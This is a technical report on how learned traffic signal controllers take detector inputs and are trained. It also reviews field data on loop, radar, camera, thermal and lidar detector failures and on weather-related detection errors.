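# Testing learned traffic signal controllers against sensor failure and bad weather

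## How a learned traffic signal controller gets and uses its inputs

Traffic signal control means dividing green time at a junction among streams of traffic that cannot all move at once. Engineers group movements that can safely run together into a phase, such as the two opposing through movements on a main road, and the signal serves one phase at a time. Historically, most cities used a plan that set the order and length of the phases in advance. Others added simple rules that react to a vehicle standing over a wire loop in the road. For about two decades, researchers have also tried learned controllers. To produce one, they have a program control simulated traffic repeatedly while a training procedure adjusts the program's decision rule until queues and delays shrink.

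A learned traffic signal controller acts only on a short list of numbers from detectors, which may be wire loops, cameras, radar, thermal cameras or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). These numbers are exact in a simulator, but detectors on a street miss vehicles, report vehicles that are not there, and sometimes stop working. Robustness testing measures how much of a controller's simulated performance remains when the numbers are wrong.

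### One turn of the control loop

Vehicles approach the junction and the detectors register them. Software then converts the raw signals into the observation, a list of numbers with a fixed length and order. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, a study led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, use a typical one. Their simulated junction has ten approach lanes, and the first ten numbers are the vehicle counts in those lanes. Eight more numbers describe the signal: an entry holds the seconds of green so far if its phase is green now, and zero otherwise. Those eighteen numbers are everything the controller has to go on. (American engineers give each of the eight main movements its own phase number and run two compatible ones together, so what most research papers call a phase is a pair in this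 study.)

Other designs use queues instead of counts. Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022), in *The Real Deal*, a review of the obstacles to street use, cite a survey in which queue length was the most common input at 38 percent, followed by the current phase at 11 percent and the vehicle count at 10 percent. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) use a junction with sixteen lanes and four phases, and give the controller only the longest queue among the lanes each phase serves. They also propose adding the time since each phase last had green, which detector faults can't corrupt because it comes from the signal's own clock.

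The controller uses the observation to select a phase. In one of the two versions that Rodrigues and Azevedo tested, it selects one every 10 seconds, with 3 seconds of yellow at each change. Kwesiga and colleagues let the interval vary because their controller has to respect minimum greens and clearance times, and they block any choice that would break those rules. The queue that gets the green then discharges while new arrivals lengthen the others. Each decision therefore changes the traffic that the detectors measure next, and a bad decision leaves a real queue that later decisions have to clear.

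### How training produces the decision rule

Reinforcement learning is a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward over time. For a signal, the actions are the phases. The reward has to express what good traffic flow means, and researchers often build it from queues. In the design of Rodrigues and Azevedo, q(p) is the longest queue that phase p serves, and the reward compares two successive moments:

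r = Σ q(p)² before − Σ q(p)² after

The paper prints the two sums in the opposite order, but a controller maximizing that reward would learn to let queues grow, so this report reverses them. Squaring gives long queues more weight, so one extra car lowers the reward by 21 points in a queue of ten but by only 3 in a queue of one.

A controller that only chased the next reward would do badly, since clearing one approach now may cause a jam elsewhere a minute later. Reinforcement learning deals with this through the action-value function, or Q-function, which Chen and colleagues write as

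Q(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the current state of the junction, a is the phase under consideration, and s′ is a possible next state. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum runs over the phases a′ available at the next decision. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. At the 0.99 that Kwesiga and colleagues use, a reward a hundred decisions away still counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward to expect from giving phase a green now and making the best possible choices from then on. Once the Q-function is known, the controller computes Q for every phase and gives green to the phase with the highest value.

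Q is hard to learn because a table with one row per state would be too large to be practical. Ten lanes that each hold between zero and twenty vehicles allow more than sixteen trillion combinations. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the observation as input and returns one value per phase. During training, the program sometimes picks a phase at random to try alternatives. After each decision, it compares the value it predicted with the reward it got plus the discounted best value of the next state, and it adjusts the network's weights to narrow the difference. Rodrigues and Azevedo trained a DQN this way for up to 80 simulated episodes of four hours each, and lowered the share of random choices from one half to one tenth over the first thousand steps.

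Kwesiga and colleagues use a different algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which one network outputs a probability for each action and a second estimates how good the current state is. The two algorithms learn differently, but once trained, both turn a list of numbers into a choice of phase.

In the usual design, the controller stops learning once it is deployed. *Using Reinforcement Learning with Partial Vehicle Detection for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control* (2018) describes engineers training the program in a simulator, moving it to the junction and connecting it to the detector, after which the Q-function no longer changes. Because its weights are fixed, the controller cannot learn from experience that a detector has failed, and it continues to use that detector's output as if it were correct.

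### What researchers compare it with

A learned controller's result means little unless it is compared with a conventional controller's. Three conventional controllers are commonly used for this comparison, and they depend on detectors to very different degrees.

Fixed-time control repeats a preset cycle of green lights. Engineers derive the plan from past traffic counts and may switch between several plans over the day. Because fixed-time control uses no detectors, detector faults do not affect it, but it also cannot respond to current traffic.

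Actuated control applies fixed rules to detector reports. It starts a green when a vehicle is waiting, extends it while vehicles keep coming, and ends it when a gap appears or the green reaches its maximum length. Kwesiga and colleagues call it the prevailing practice in the field and criticize earlier studies for testing mainly against fixed-time plans. A learned controller's measured improvement depends on the baseline. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a simulation of a single junction, the same learned controller cut delay by 46.3 percent against fixed-time control and by 34.4 percent against actuated control.

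Max pressure is a rule from control theory that involves no learning. It calculates each phase's pressure by subtracting the queue on the road the vehicles would enter from the queue upstream of the junction, then gives green to the phase with the highest pressure. A phase with nine vehicles waiting and no queue ahead has a pressure of nine, so it goes before a phase with twelve waiting and four queued ahead, which has a pressure of eight. The rule needs queue measurements on both sides of the junction, so it requires at least as much detector data as many learned controllers. Some learned controllers build on the same idea, including the widely used PressLight.

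Controllers are usually scored by average travel time, the mean time vehicles take to cross the simulated network. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for moving controllers from simulation to real streets, uses it as the main measure for sensing faults. Some studies instead report delay, which is travel time minus the time the trip would take on an empty road. Percentage changes in the two are not directly comparable. If a trip takes 100 seconds and 40 of them are delay, a 30 percent cut in delay shortens the trip by only 12 percent.

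The simulator can compute whichever measure a study uses directly from the simulated vehicles, so a tester can feed the controller false readings and still measure exactly what happened to the traffic. At a real junction, the same faulty detectors may be the only source of data for that measure.

### The true state and the observation

Al Rafi and colleagues describe a real controller as receiving o = h(s) rather than s, the true state of traffic on the road. The function h stands for everything between the road and the controller, including where the detectors are, how far they reach, and what errors they make. In ordinary training, h does not degrade the data, and the controller gets exact counts or queues directly from the simulator.

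Even a working detector loses information. A camera that covers the last 50 metres before the stop line fits about seven queued cars in view, so it reports seven whether the queue is seven cars long or thirty. Faults cause further loss, because a lane whose detector has failed and reports zero looks the same as an empty lane. Chen and colleagues call this merging of different situations into one "state aliasing". A decision rule that uses only the current observation cannot tell these situations apart, however well it is trained.

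The standard model behind reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that the controller knows the state. The partially observable version instead uses a probability, Pr(o | s), of receiving observation o when the true state is s. A controller built on it keeps a running estimate of which states are likely, given everything it has received so far. This takes much more computation. Chen and colleagues found that the simpler model is dominant in signal control, so most learned controllers treat the observation they receive as the true state.

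Most of the experiments share this assumption. According to Al Rafi and colleagues, the majority of evaluations report how a controller performs only under the conditions it trained in, not what happens once those conditions change. Chen and colleagues cite a survey in which 67 percent of papers named no particular source for the data their controllers would need. The typical published gain comes from a trial in which h made no errors in either training or evaluation, so the effect of detector errors is untested.

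The Georgia Tech study is careful, but it does not test faulty inputs. It compares the learned controller with a strong baseline, an actuated controller with detection on every movement and timings that the researchers optimized separately for each demand pattern. Over ten two-hour runs on a familiar pattern, the learned controller reduced average delay by 11 to 31 percent, depending on the movement. The "robustness" in the paper's title means robustness to changes in demand. A controller trained on a single pattern did worse than actuated control on two important eastbound movements when given a very different pattern, while one trained on three patterns stayed ahead on most movements. All these runs used exact lane counts, which Kwesiga and colleagues assume connected vehicles or video will supply. They leave imperfect data and sensor failures to future research. The single-pattern result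 is still relevant because it shows that a learned controller can lose its advantage when its inputs are correct but unfamiliar.

A few studies have tested sensor problems. Rodrigues and Azevedo simulated sensor failure in 2019. According to them, an earlier study of Tehran's network had tested sensor noise. Al Rafi and colleagues included noisy, failed and short-range detectors in their 2026 benchmark. Such tests are a small part of the literature, and the large gains reported in papers come mostly from studies that didn't include them.

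### Learned controllers on real streets

A trial in the German town of Lemgo deployed a signal controller based on reinforcement learning, so Chen and colleagues' 2022 statement that they knew of no such deployment is out of date. The research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA and its partners ran the project from early 2020 to August 2022 and trained the controller in a simulation of the actual junction. Fraunhofer's *traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence* adds that the simulation used rush-hour traffic volumes measured there.

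*Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), which presents the training software, states that the junction's existing sensors could not supply the inputs the controller had trained on, and that the site needed additional cameras or radar. The team installed both. Müller's slides on the field experience, *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen* (2024), report that the image-recognition network learned from about 6,400 daytime pictures taken from 18 camera positions in varied weather. The first wireless link between the sensors and the roadside cabinet had dropouts, and a lower-frequency link was more stable.

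The trial compared the learned controller with the conventional one nine times, for periods of one to several hours with similar traffic volumes. Travel time was about 10 percent lower on average with the learned controller. These times came from the cameras, which could not register vehicles queuing beyond their field of view, so the team checked the result against Google's data from moving vehicles over 300 metres in each direction. That data also showed a reduction. Nine comparisons at one junction are good evidence that the method can work on a street, but they are too few to show how it performs during rare faults. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Whitepaper KI4LSA* (2023) describes the system as a prototype and cautions that such a controller responds optimally only to situations it has learned.

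Later German work has extended the method to several junctions at once, and its published gains come from simulation. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK*, which ran to the end of 2025, set out to evaluate linked junctions in a model of a street in Bremerhaven. In Ingolstadt, a consortium developed a learned network controller that adjusts timing parameters which existing signal hardware can accept. According to the consortium's final report, *Künstliche Intelligenz im Verkehrssystem Ingolstadts (KIVI)*, readings from real wire loops pass through a traffic model, which estimates conditions across the network before the controller acts. A loop error would therefore reach the controller spread or softened by the model. The project also equipped three junctions with thermal cameras and lidar. In the first simulated tests, Meeß, Gerner and colleagues (2024) found traffic flow more than 20 percent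 better than under the city's existing control.

The live systems that made news in 2025 and 2026 are harder to classify. San Anselmo in California has run an AI-based controller at its busiest junction since August 2025. US DOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes a system that tracks cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians in three dimensions, simulates the traffic up to ten times a second, and picks the best of the permitted signal plans. Time spent in traffic there fell by about 30 percent. In Beijing's Haidian district, 19 junctions use AI cameras and a large model that generates about 200 candidate timing plans within 50 seconds. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that average speed rose by about 21 percent at 13 of them. Neither account mentions reinforcement learning, and searching among simulated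 or generated plans differs from applying a trained decision rule. By contrast, the Toronto controller in US DOT's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) uses deep reinforcement learning, but its gain of up to 19 percent comes from a simulation.

Lemgo therefore remains the best-documented case of a reinforcement-learning controller in live traffic. Like the systems in San Anselmo and Haidian, it depends on detailed, continuous tracking of road users. In Lemgo and Haidian, this tracking comes largely from cameras. The gains reported from San Anselmo and Haidian are overall averages, with no separate figures for hours when rain, darkness or a broken sensor degraded the view.

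## How detectors break down, and how often

Many detector faults are unrelated to weather. A wire breaks under the road, a circuit card loses power, a radar unit slips on its pole, or a message never reaches the controller. Each fault puts a different wrong number into the observation, and some of those numbers are the same as for an empty road.

### How a loop, a radar and a camera produce a reading

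The US Federal Highway Administration distinguishes intrusive detectors, which lie on or under the road surface, from non-intrusive ones beside or above it. The standard intrusive detector is the wire loop, a few turns of wire in the pavement of a lane. A circuit card in the roadside cabinet sends an alternating current through the loop, and the metal body of a vehicle lowers the loop's inductance. When the change passes a set threshold, the card switches its output on until the vehicle leaves. Engineers refer to this signal as a call.

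A loop's output is only ever on or off, and all other measurements are derived from it. The number of switches from off to on gives a vehicle count, and the share of time the output is on gives occupancy. A single loop can't measure speed directly (*Measuring Traffic*, 2008). That takes two loops close together and the time a vehicle takes to travel between them. Loops don't measure queues either, although many learned controllers need queue data. Chen and colleagues describe how SURTRAC, an adaptive controller in use on streets, corrects its queue estimates by comparing counts from upstream detectors with counts at the stop line.

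A radar unit mounted high on a pole sends out radio waves and locates vehicles by their reflections. When a vehicle enters a zone that an engineer has defined, the unit sends the controller the same kind of call as a loop would. Smaglik, Riffle and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Identification of Traffic Detector Malfunctions*, a report for Oregon's transport department, explain that radar relies on motion, so the first units at junctions covered only approaching traffic, not vehicles standing at the stop line. One unit can watch several lanes, but a truck may hide the car behind it. In the research they review, false calls (a report without a vehicle) and missed calls (a vehicle without a report) came to between 0.4 and 6.1 percent of vehicles in good weather.

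Cameras also detect vehicles within zones. Older video detectors compare the pixels in a zone with a picture of the empty road, while newer ones use a neural network to find vehicles and track them from frame to frame. A camera can supply positions and queue lengths as well as calls, but only for vehicles in view.

### What each fault sends to the controller

A stuck-at-zero detector keeps reporting that no vehicle is present. California's freeway data archive, PeMS, checks every detector's readings once a day. One of its diagnoses, listed in Rajagopal and Varaiya's *Health of California's Loop Detector System* (2007), is "card off", which means the detector reports too many zeros, probably because its card has no power. A single zero could also mean an empty lane, but a longer record can help tell the two apart. *A City-Scale Dataset of Traffic Flows, Travel Times, and Urban Context* (2026),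 which covers 70 traffic sensors, treats an unbroken hour of zeros as a sign of an inactive sensor. That rule works less well on side streets late at night, when an hour can pass without a vehicle, than on busy roads during the day.

A stuck-on detector keeps its output on after the vehicle has gone. Occupancy climbs to 100 percent, as if the lane were permanently full, but the count drops to zero because the output never switches from off to on again. A controller can therefore respond as if there were a jam or an empty road, depending on which measurement it uses. PeMS checks for this contradiction by flagging loops that have occupancy but no flow. It also flags loops that repeat one non-zero value, which a controller could easily treat as a small, steady queue.

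Intermittent faults are harder to catch. Smaglik and colleagues give the example of a loop that fails for three minutes and then works for one. If the loop sends zeros while it is out, the controller gets what looks like a lull in traffic, followed by a minute of correct data. Conventional signal equipment mainly checks for long silences, endless calls or an implausible number of calls, and a loop that keeps recovering may never reach those limits. A detector can also drop a call while the vehicle is still waiting, which leaves the controller with no record of that vehicle.

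Miscounting produces numbers that are wrong but plausible. Research for Caltrans, California's transport department, dealt with two forms that are hard to diagnose in the field. In splashover, a loop registers a vehicle from the next lane, so an empty lane appears occupied. In pulse breakup, one vehicle causes two or more pulses, so the loop counts it more than once. Smaglik and colleagues found large overcounts and undercounts when they compared controller logs with drone video. One loop on US 26 in Sandy, Oregon, logged 198 calls against 100 in the video, and one on Route 22 in Salem logged 48 against 100.

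Small counting errors can also build up. If a controller estimates a queue by subtracting departures from arrivals, any vehicle that the stop-line detector misses stays in the estimate. At 600 vehicles an hour, missing 2 percent of departures adds 12 nonexistent vehicles to the estimate within an hour, unless something resets the count. The detector can also drift if its sensitivity no longer suits the loop. Smaglik and colleagues cite work in Washington State that traced inaccurate truck counts to sensitivity problems in pairs of loops.

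A detector that works perfectly can still give the controller wrong data if its zone is misaligned or wrongly mapped. A radar unit that moves on its mount covers the wrong patch of road. A wrong entry in a configuration table assigns one lane's vehicles to another, which matters to a learned controller because it relies on a fixed order of inputs. Two zones at the Salem junction may have had their labels swapped. The video showed 59 calls averaging 9.4 seconds in the first zone and 78 averaging 7.8 seconds in the second, while the log had 76 calls averaging 8.0 seconds for the first and 59 averaging 9.3 seconds for the second. Each zone's log closely matches the other zone's video, which suggests a swap, but the same pattern would appear if the researchers had mixed up the zones when matching the two records. Swapped labels can make a lane with a queue read as empty and an empty lane read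 as full. Chen and colleagues add that agencies choose different zone sizes and reporting intervals, so the same number may describe a different stretch of road at another site.

The last group of faults occurs after the detector has taken its measurement. Chen and colleagues report that agencies described unreliable connections as a major problem, with weak signals causing lost or late data. If data arrive 30 seconds late, a controller that decides every 10 seconds acts on the queue as it was three decisions earlier. When a message is lost, the receiving software has to supply a value. Inserting a zero makes the road look empty, and repeating the last value freezes the reading.

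Some systems send an error code to mark gaps in their data, but the code helps only if the software uses it. *Reconstructing the Traffic State by Fusion of Heterogeneous Data* (2009) describes a freeway case in which error bits marked about 20 minutes of data as faulty. A reconstruction that ignored those bits produced a traffic pattern that never occurred.

### How often detectors fail

The best-known failure rates come from freeways. Al Rafi and colleagues base the sensor-failure settings of their benchmark partly on a study by Hutchins, Ihler and Smyth, which followed 2,263 freeway loop detectors for seven months. A quarter of the loops reported no data at all, and the rest were missing 29 percent of their measurements on average. Assuming every loop should have sent the same amount of data, about 47 percent of the total was missing. The benchmark represents failure as a false zero, but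 these figures cover only missing data and don't show how often a loop reported a false zero.

Rajagopal and Varaiya studied PeMS diagnoses from three Caltrans districts over 27 months, from January 2005 to March 2007. California had about 25,000 loops, and on a typical day in 2005 only 60 percent of the network gave reliable data. In late 2005, about 40 percent of detectors in the San Francisco Bay Area and 35 percent around Los Angeles counted as failed on a given day, compared with 5 percent around San Diego. Rajagopal and Varaiya suspect that good maintenance in San Diego and neglect elsewhere explain the gap, but they can't confirm this from their data. The PeMS tests don't check whether a plausible reading is correct, so the share of accurate detectors was probably lower than the share that passed.

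Caltrans then sent crews to inspect loops in the two worse districts. Their notes from 9,310 visits show that equipment in the cabinet was often at fault while the wire in the road was intact. The table gives the share of reports that mention each cause. A report could list several causes or none.

| Cause noted by the crew | San Francisco Bay Area | Los Angeles and Ventura |
|---|---:|---:|
| Modem or detector card | 26.2% | 40.1% |
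| Missing parts | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Broken or damaged loop | 12.5% | 21.6% |
| Construction work | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| No power | 4.0% | 8.5% |

Newer data have fewer gaps but are still incomplete. *Choosing models for network-wide freeway speed estimation and forecasting* (2026) examines roadside radar data from the Dallas–Fort Worth region for 13 weekdays in September 2022. In a typical hour, 89 percent of the 643 road links with detectors reported data. The median link reported in 85 percent of the hours, and 34 links reported in fewer than half. In the city dataset of 70 sensors, between 16 and 20 percent of readings counted as invalid, depending on how long a run of zeros had to be before it was treated as invalid.

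Freeway figures may not apply to traffic signals. Freeway detectors send their readings to a distant control centre over telephone lines or mobile networks, whereas a loop at a junction usually connects by cable to a cabinet on the same corner. A controller that runs in that cabinet avoids many of the communication faults in the California data, but one that runs on a remote server or needs queue data from neighbouring junctions is still exposed to them.

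In the Oregon study, Smaglik and colleagues directly checked 79 detection zones at six signalized intersections, 70 with loops and 9 with radar. Assistants noted from the drone video when vehicles entered and left each zone, and the team compared those times with the controller's log. A zone passed if its number of calls was within 10 percent of the video count and the length of its calls did not differ significantly from the video. Of the 79 zones, 45 passed. Of the 34 that failed, 27 failed on the number of calls and 7 failed only on their length.

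Smaglik and colleagues warn that a zone that failed their check may have nothing wrong with it and that a technician would have to confirm a fault, so the 43 percent is not a fault rate. About half of the zones with a wrong number of calls had fewer than 30 vehicles in the video, so a difference of one to three calls could be enough to fail them. One failed with five calls for six vehicles. The selection of sites, on the other hand, makes faults look rarer, because the team rejected one candidate junction for having too much broken data and considered only zones that were active in the log, which excluded completely dead detectors. An earlier Oregon study that they cite found a similar accuracy problem, with only 42 percent of its zones passing a comparison with human observation.

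The freeway studies are still the closest evidence on outages, and they report that from 5 to 40 percent of detectors are out of action. The Oregon results are about detectors that work but are inaccurate.

### How long faults last and whether they cluster

The California loops fell into two groups, one of which never worked. In 2006, 25 percent of loops in the Bay Area, 16 percent around Los Angeles and 4 percent around San Diego were in a failed state all year, not counting communication failures. Repairs rarely helped. Crews claimed to have fixed about 9 percent of the permanently failed loops they visited, but many of those soon turned out to be still broken.

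Most other loops failed and recovered repeatedly, often with no repair. Between 48 and 61 percent of failures lasted a single day, depending on the district. The median Bay Area loop switched between working and failed seven times per 100 days in 2006, compared with once around San Diego. Because PeMS assigns one diagnosis per day, these figures don't measure how often a loop drops out for a few minutes, which is long enough to affect many signal decisions.

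Short and permanent failures also differ in how they cluster. In California, all the loops at a location share one cabinet, with one controller, one modem and one power supply, and up to 20 controllers can share a telephone line. When Rajagopal and Varaiya plotted every detector's status by day, they found dates when large groups stopped sending data together. Permanent failures were more scattered. In the Bay Area in 2004, about 100 controllers had permanently lost all their loops, while about 600 had lost only some. *Reconstructing the Traffic State by Fusion of Heterogeneous Data* likewise describes communication failures that temporarily cut off data from a whole road section, and poor installation that permanently disables one or a few detectors.

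Outages in the Texas data were far from independent. If each of the 643 links failed independently, the share reporting would almost always stay within about four percentage points of 89 percent. Instead, it was 71 percent or lower in the worst tenth of hours, and on one day a system-wide outage left only 5 percent of links reporting.

At a single junction, which detectors fail together depends on the equipment. A broken loop usually affects one lane, but when a radar unit or camera that covers a whole approach fails, the controller loses data for every lane of that approach. A faulty data link can cut off data from all approaches at once while the signal keeps running. A power cut to the cabinet normally turns off the signal too, so the controller has no decisions to make.

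## What rain, snow, fog and darkness do to vehicle detection

A detector can give wrong readings in bad weather even when nothing in it is broken. In fog, a camera still sends pictures on time, but the cars in them barely stand out from the road. The errors disappear when the fog lifts, so a technician who inspects the camera the next day may find no fault.

Engineers who test detectors at junctions usually count missed calls and false calls. They sometimes also count stuck-on calls, which continue after the vehicle has left, and dropped calls, which end too early. Most tests find these errors by comparing the detector with wire loops, which don't need light or a clear view.

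### How weather and light cause errors

Fog and falling snow reduce contrast, and an older video detector places a call only if a zone looks different enough from the empty road. Fog turns car and road a similar grey, so the detector misses the car. The effect is worst in zones far from the camera because more fog lies in between. Some systems measure the loss of contrast and switch to a fail-safe mode that places constant calls. *Evaluation of Video Detection Systems Volume 4* (Medina, Benekohal and Chitturi, 2009) reports that two of three systems tested in Illinois did so in dense fog. This mode prevents missed calls but produces very long false or stuck-on calls.

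Neural network detectors also miss vehicles in fog. Elshebli, Erdos and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Weather, Lighting, and Camera Viewpoint*, found that softened edges made their detector miss distant and partly hidden vehicles. Sometimes the network found a vehicle but drew too small a box around it, and a filter for removing specks discarded the detection. In both rain and fog, dark grey and black vehicles had more gaps in detection than other vehicles.

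Rain causes false calls because a wet road reflects light. Headlights from a car in one lane shine onto the detection zone of the next lane, and the detector registers a vehicle that isn't there. Medina and colleagues traced most false calls on rainy nights to such reflections. They also found that when a signal head for the opposing traffic changed colour, its green light reflected off the wet pavement and set off false calls in two of the systems. These last errors follow the signal's phase changes, so a test that adds false calls at random times would not reproduce them.

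In the dark, a video detector may register only a car's headlights. The headlight beams reach the detection zone before the car does, so the call starts too early. If the car stops with its headlights just beyond the far edge of the zone, the detector drops the call while the car is still waiting.

Wind moves the camera, but the detection zones stay fixed in the picture, so a kerb or a patch of snow can slide into a zone and cause a false call. Movement can also split a correct call into several short calls for one vehicle. In sunlight, a tall vehicle can throw its shadow across the next lane, which may produce a false call, and glare from a low sun can hide vehicles. Raindrops, snow or ice on the lens block or distort every zone in the part of the picture they cover until the lens clears or someone cleans it.

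Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but snow interferes with it. Ansariyar, Taherpour and colleagues (2024) explain in *Comparative Analysis of LiDAR and CCTV Sensor Accuracy at Signalized Intersections* that snow or ice on the housing blocks the beams, causing missed vehicles, and that flakes in the air scatter the pulses, adding noise to the data. Radar works better in fog because its wavelength is a centimetre or more, far larger than a fog droplet. Heavy rain and wet snow scatter more of the radar signal than fog does, and wind can shake the unit on its mount.

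Thermal sensors measure the infrared energy that comes from the road and the vehicles on it. According to Zender (2016), in *Evaluation of Vehicle Detection Systems for Traffic Signal System Operations*, a vehicle's signal is proportional to a product of two differences:

signal ∝ (ε_road − ε_vehicle) × (T_road − T_sky)

Here ε is emissivity, a measure of how readily a surface gives off heat radiation, and T is absolute temperature. The sky matters because the vehicle's body reflects it. A clear sky is much colder than the road, but fog or low cloud is closer to the road's temperature, which shrinks the second difference and makes the vehicle harder to detect.

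### Older video systems in rain, snow and fog

The Illinois test gives the most detailed error rates, but they are out of date. It used mid-2000s products called Autoscope, Iteris and Peek, and the fog recordings date from November 2005 to January 2007.

Medina and colleagues mounted the three cameras side by side, about 12 metres above one approach to a junction in Rantoul. Each camera covered three lanes, with one detection zone per lane at the stop line and another about 76 metres upstream. The manufacturers or their distributors set up the systems and had two chances to adjust them. A program compared every call with detections from loops in the same places, and the researchers checked each suspected error on video.

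The table shows the lowest and highest averages among the three systems. False calls are a share of all the calls a system placed, and missed calls are a share of the vehicles that passed.

| Condition | False calls at the stop line | Missed calls upstream |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cloudy noon, calm | 3.5–7.0% | 0.6–1.7% |
| Rain by day | 9.5–11.7% | 0–1.0% |
| Light fog by day | 7.5–10.0% | 0–0.4% |
| Dense fog by day | 5.7–8.4% | 13.7–40.2% |
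| Snow by day | 64.2–91.1% | 7.4–23.4% |
| Calm night | 6.2–29.5% | 0.1–1.9% |
| Rain at night | 24.0–47.1% | 0.5–5.5% |
| Snow at night | 65.0–83.2% | 0–4.3% |

Snow had the largest effect on false calls. During nine hours of daytime snow, the loops at the stop line registered 553 vehicles, while Iteris placed 2,030 calls in the same zones, Autoscope 4,150 and Peek 7,998. A controller that uses vehicle counts would have received roughly 4 to 14 times the real number. Most of the extra calls came from the edges between white snow and dark tyre tracks, especially when wind moved the cameras. At night, false calls were most frequent when snow covered only part of the road and the wind was blowing. The three systems still missed only 0 to 1.6 percent of the vehicles at the stop line.

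Dense fog mainly caused missed and constant calls. Iteris spent 77 percent of the 250 minutes in fail-safe mode, which places a constant call, and Autoscope spent 14 percent. The false-call rates in the table understate this because a constant call counts at most once, however long it lasts. Iteris still missed 71 of 517 vehicles at the upstream zones, all in the remaining 23 percent of the time, since a zone that calls constantly can't miss a vehicle. Peek had no fail-safe mode and missed 40 percent of vehicles upstream, including 57 percent of those in the left-most lane.

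Dropped calls were rare. On rainy nights the three systems together dropped 25 calls at the stop line, compared with three on calm nights with similar traffic. Iteris dropped 20 of the 25. Stuck-on calls also increased on rainy nights, to almost 10 percent of Iteris's calls in the left-most lane, and Medina and colleagues found no clear cause for them.

Bad weather occasionally improved detection. Iteris missed 36 of 2,180 vehicles upstream in calm, cloudy weather but none of 1,254 in daytime rain, because more drivers had their headlights on. Peek missed 19 percent of vehicles in the right-hand lane on calm nights and 3 percent in night-time snow, though the snow figure is based on 69 vehicles.

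Averages can also hide large differences between days with the same weather. In the right-hand lane, about 25 percent of Autoscope's calls were false on two rainy days, but only 4 percent on a third. A tester using these data to simulate rain therefore needs a range of error rates, because a single average would match few actual days.

An older test in Indiana measured the effect of darkness alone. Grenard, Bullock and Tarko compared two video systems with loops at a junction in West Lafayette in *Evaluation of Selected Video Detection Systems at Signalized Intersections* (Purdue University, November 2001). The effective length of the detection zone grew from an average of 23.7 feet (7.2 metres) by day to 67.7 feet (20.6 metres) at night. At 30 miles an hour, a car takes one more second to cover the extra 44 feet. The longer zones hid some of the gaps in traffic at which actuated control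 would have ended a green, so greens ran longer than they should have.

Grenard and colleagues also found that at night the video systems lost waiting vehicles that had pulled past the stop line, because the cameras often detected only headlights. Extending the detection zone forward by several feet helps, but left-turning cars and pedestrians may then cross it and cause false calls. Lighting the junction with a 400-watt sodium lamp worked better. Staff of Indiana's transport department confirmed the problems in spot checks at more than a dozen other junctions. Because detection at night was imprecise, Grenard's team advised against using video at all for dilemma-zone protection, which holds a green for fast vehicles that are too close to stop comfortably. They also judged the systems' counts of turning vehicles too inaccurate for designing signal timings.

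### Radar, thermal sensors and lidar compared with cameras

In 2015, Zender tested eight detection systems on one approach to a junction in Moscow, Idaho. Four used video, one used radar, one used a thermal camera, and two combined video with radar. The table gives the average rate of false calls in the through lanes for each type.

| Type | Day | Night | Favourable | Wind | Rain | Snow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
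| Video | 4.2% | 17.8% | 5.2% | 7.4% | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Radar | 1.4% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 6.1% | 4.5–5.5% | 7.0% |
| Thermal | 5.4% | 21.9% | 5.5% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| Video and radar | 4.8% | 13.2% | 5.0% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 10.1% |

(Zender gives two different values for the radar unit in rain.)

These rates look far lower than the Illinois ones, partly because Zender divides false calls by the number of loop detections instead of by the system's own calls. By Zender's measure, Peek's false-call rate in daytime snow in Illinois would be about 1,300 percent. Missed calls in the through lanes stayed below 4 percent for every detector type in every condition. Radar missed no vehicles by day but 3.4 percent at night, which is odd because radar doesn't need light.

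Radar had the fewest false calls by day and at night, but the evidence on weather is weak. The snow data cover three hours on one day, with 182 vehicles in the through lanes, so a difference of one percentage point is about two vehicles. The thesis marks even differences this small as statistically significant, but the sample is too small to support that. The "favourable" hours also include both day and night. Radar's false-call rate in those hours was 3.5 percent, about twice its rate in the separate day and night samples, so the choice of hours affected the rate almost as much as the wind did.

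The thermal camera's result at night is surprising because darkness should hardly affect a thermal camera. Zender cites an earlier 24-hour test in which two thermal systems performed almost the same day and night. The Idaho test used only one thermal camera, so a poor installation could explain the difference. The layout of the junction also affected the results. In the left-turn lane, false-call rates were between 11 and 30 percent even in favourable weather, mainly because drivers turning left from the side street cut across the empty lane.

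Radar did much worse in an earlier Illinois test of two units, reported in *Field Evaluation of Smart Sensor Vehicle Detectors at Intersections* (Medina, Benekohal and Ramezani, 2013). The false-call rate was at most 4 percent in good weather, but it rose to as much as 17 percent in rain and exceeded 50 percent in one upstream zone in wind. In snow it reached 56 percent, and the radar also missed up to 12 percent of vehicles. One unit placed most of its false calls in snow when no vehicle was near the zone, and the other when a vehicle was in the next lane. Together, the Idaho and Illinois results suggest that radar handles darkness well, but they do not show that it is reliable in snow.

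Sensors in the pavement don't depend on visibility, but snow could still affect them indirectly. Drivers who can't see the lane markings may stray from the middle of their lane, and a sensor in the next lane may then detect them.

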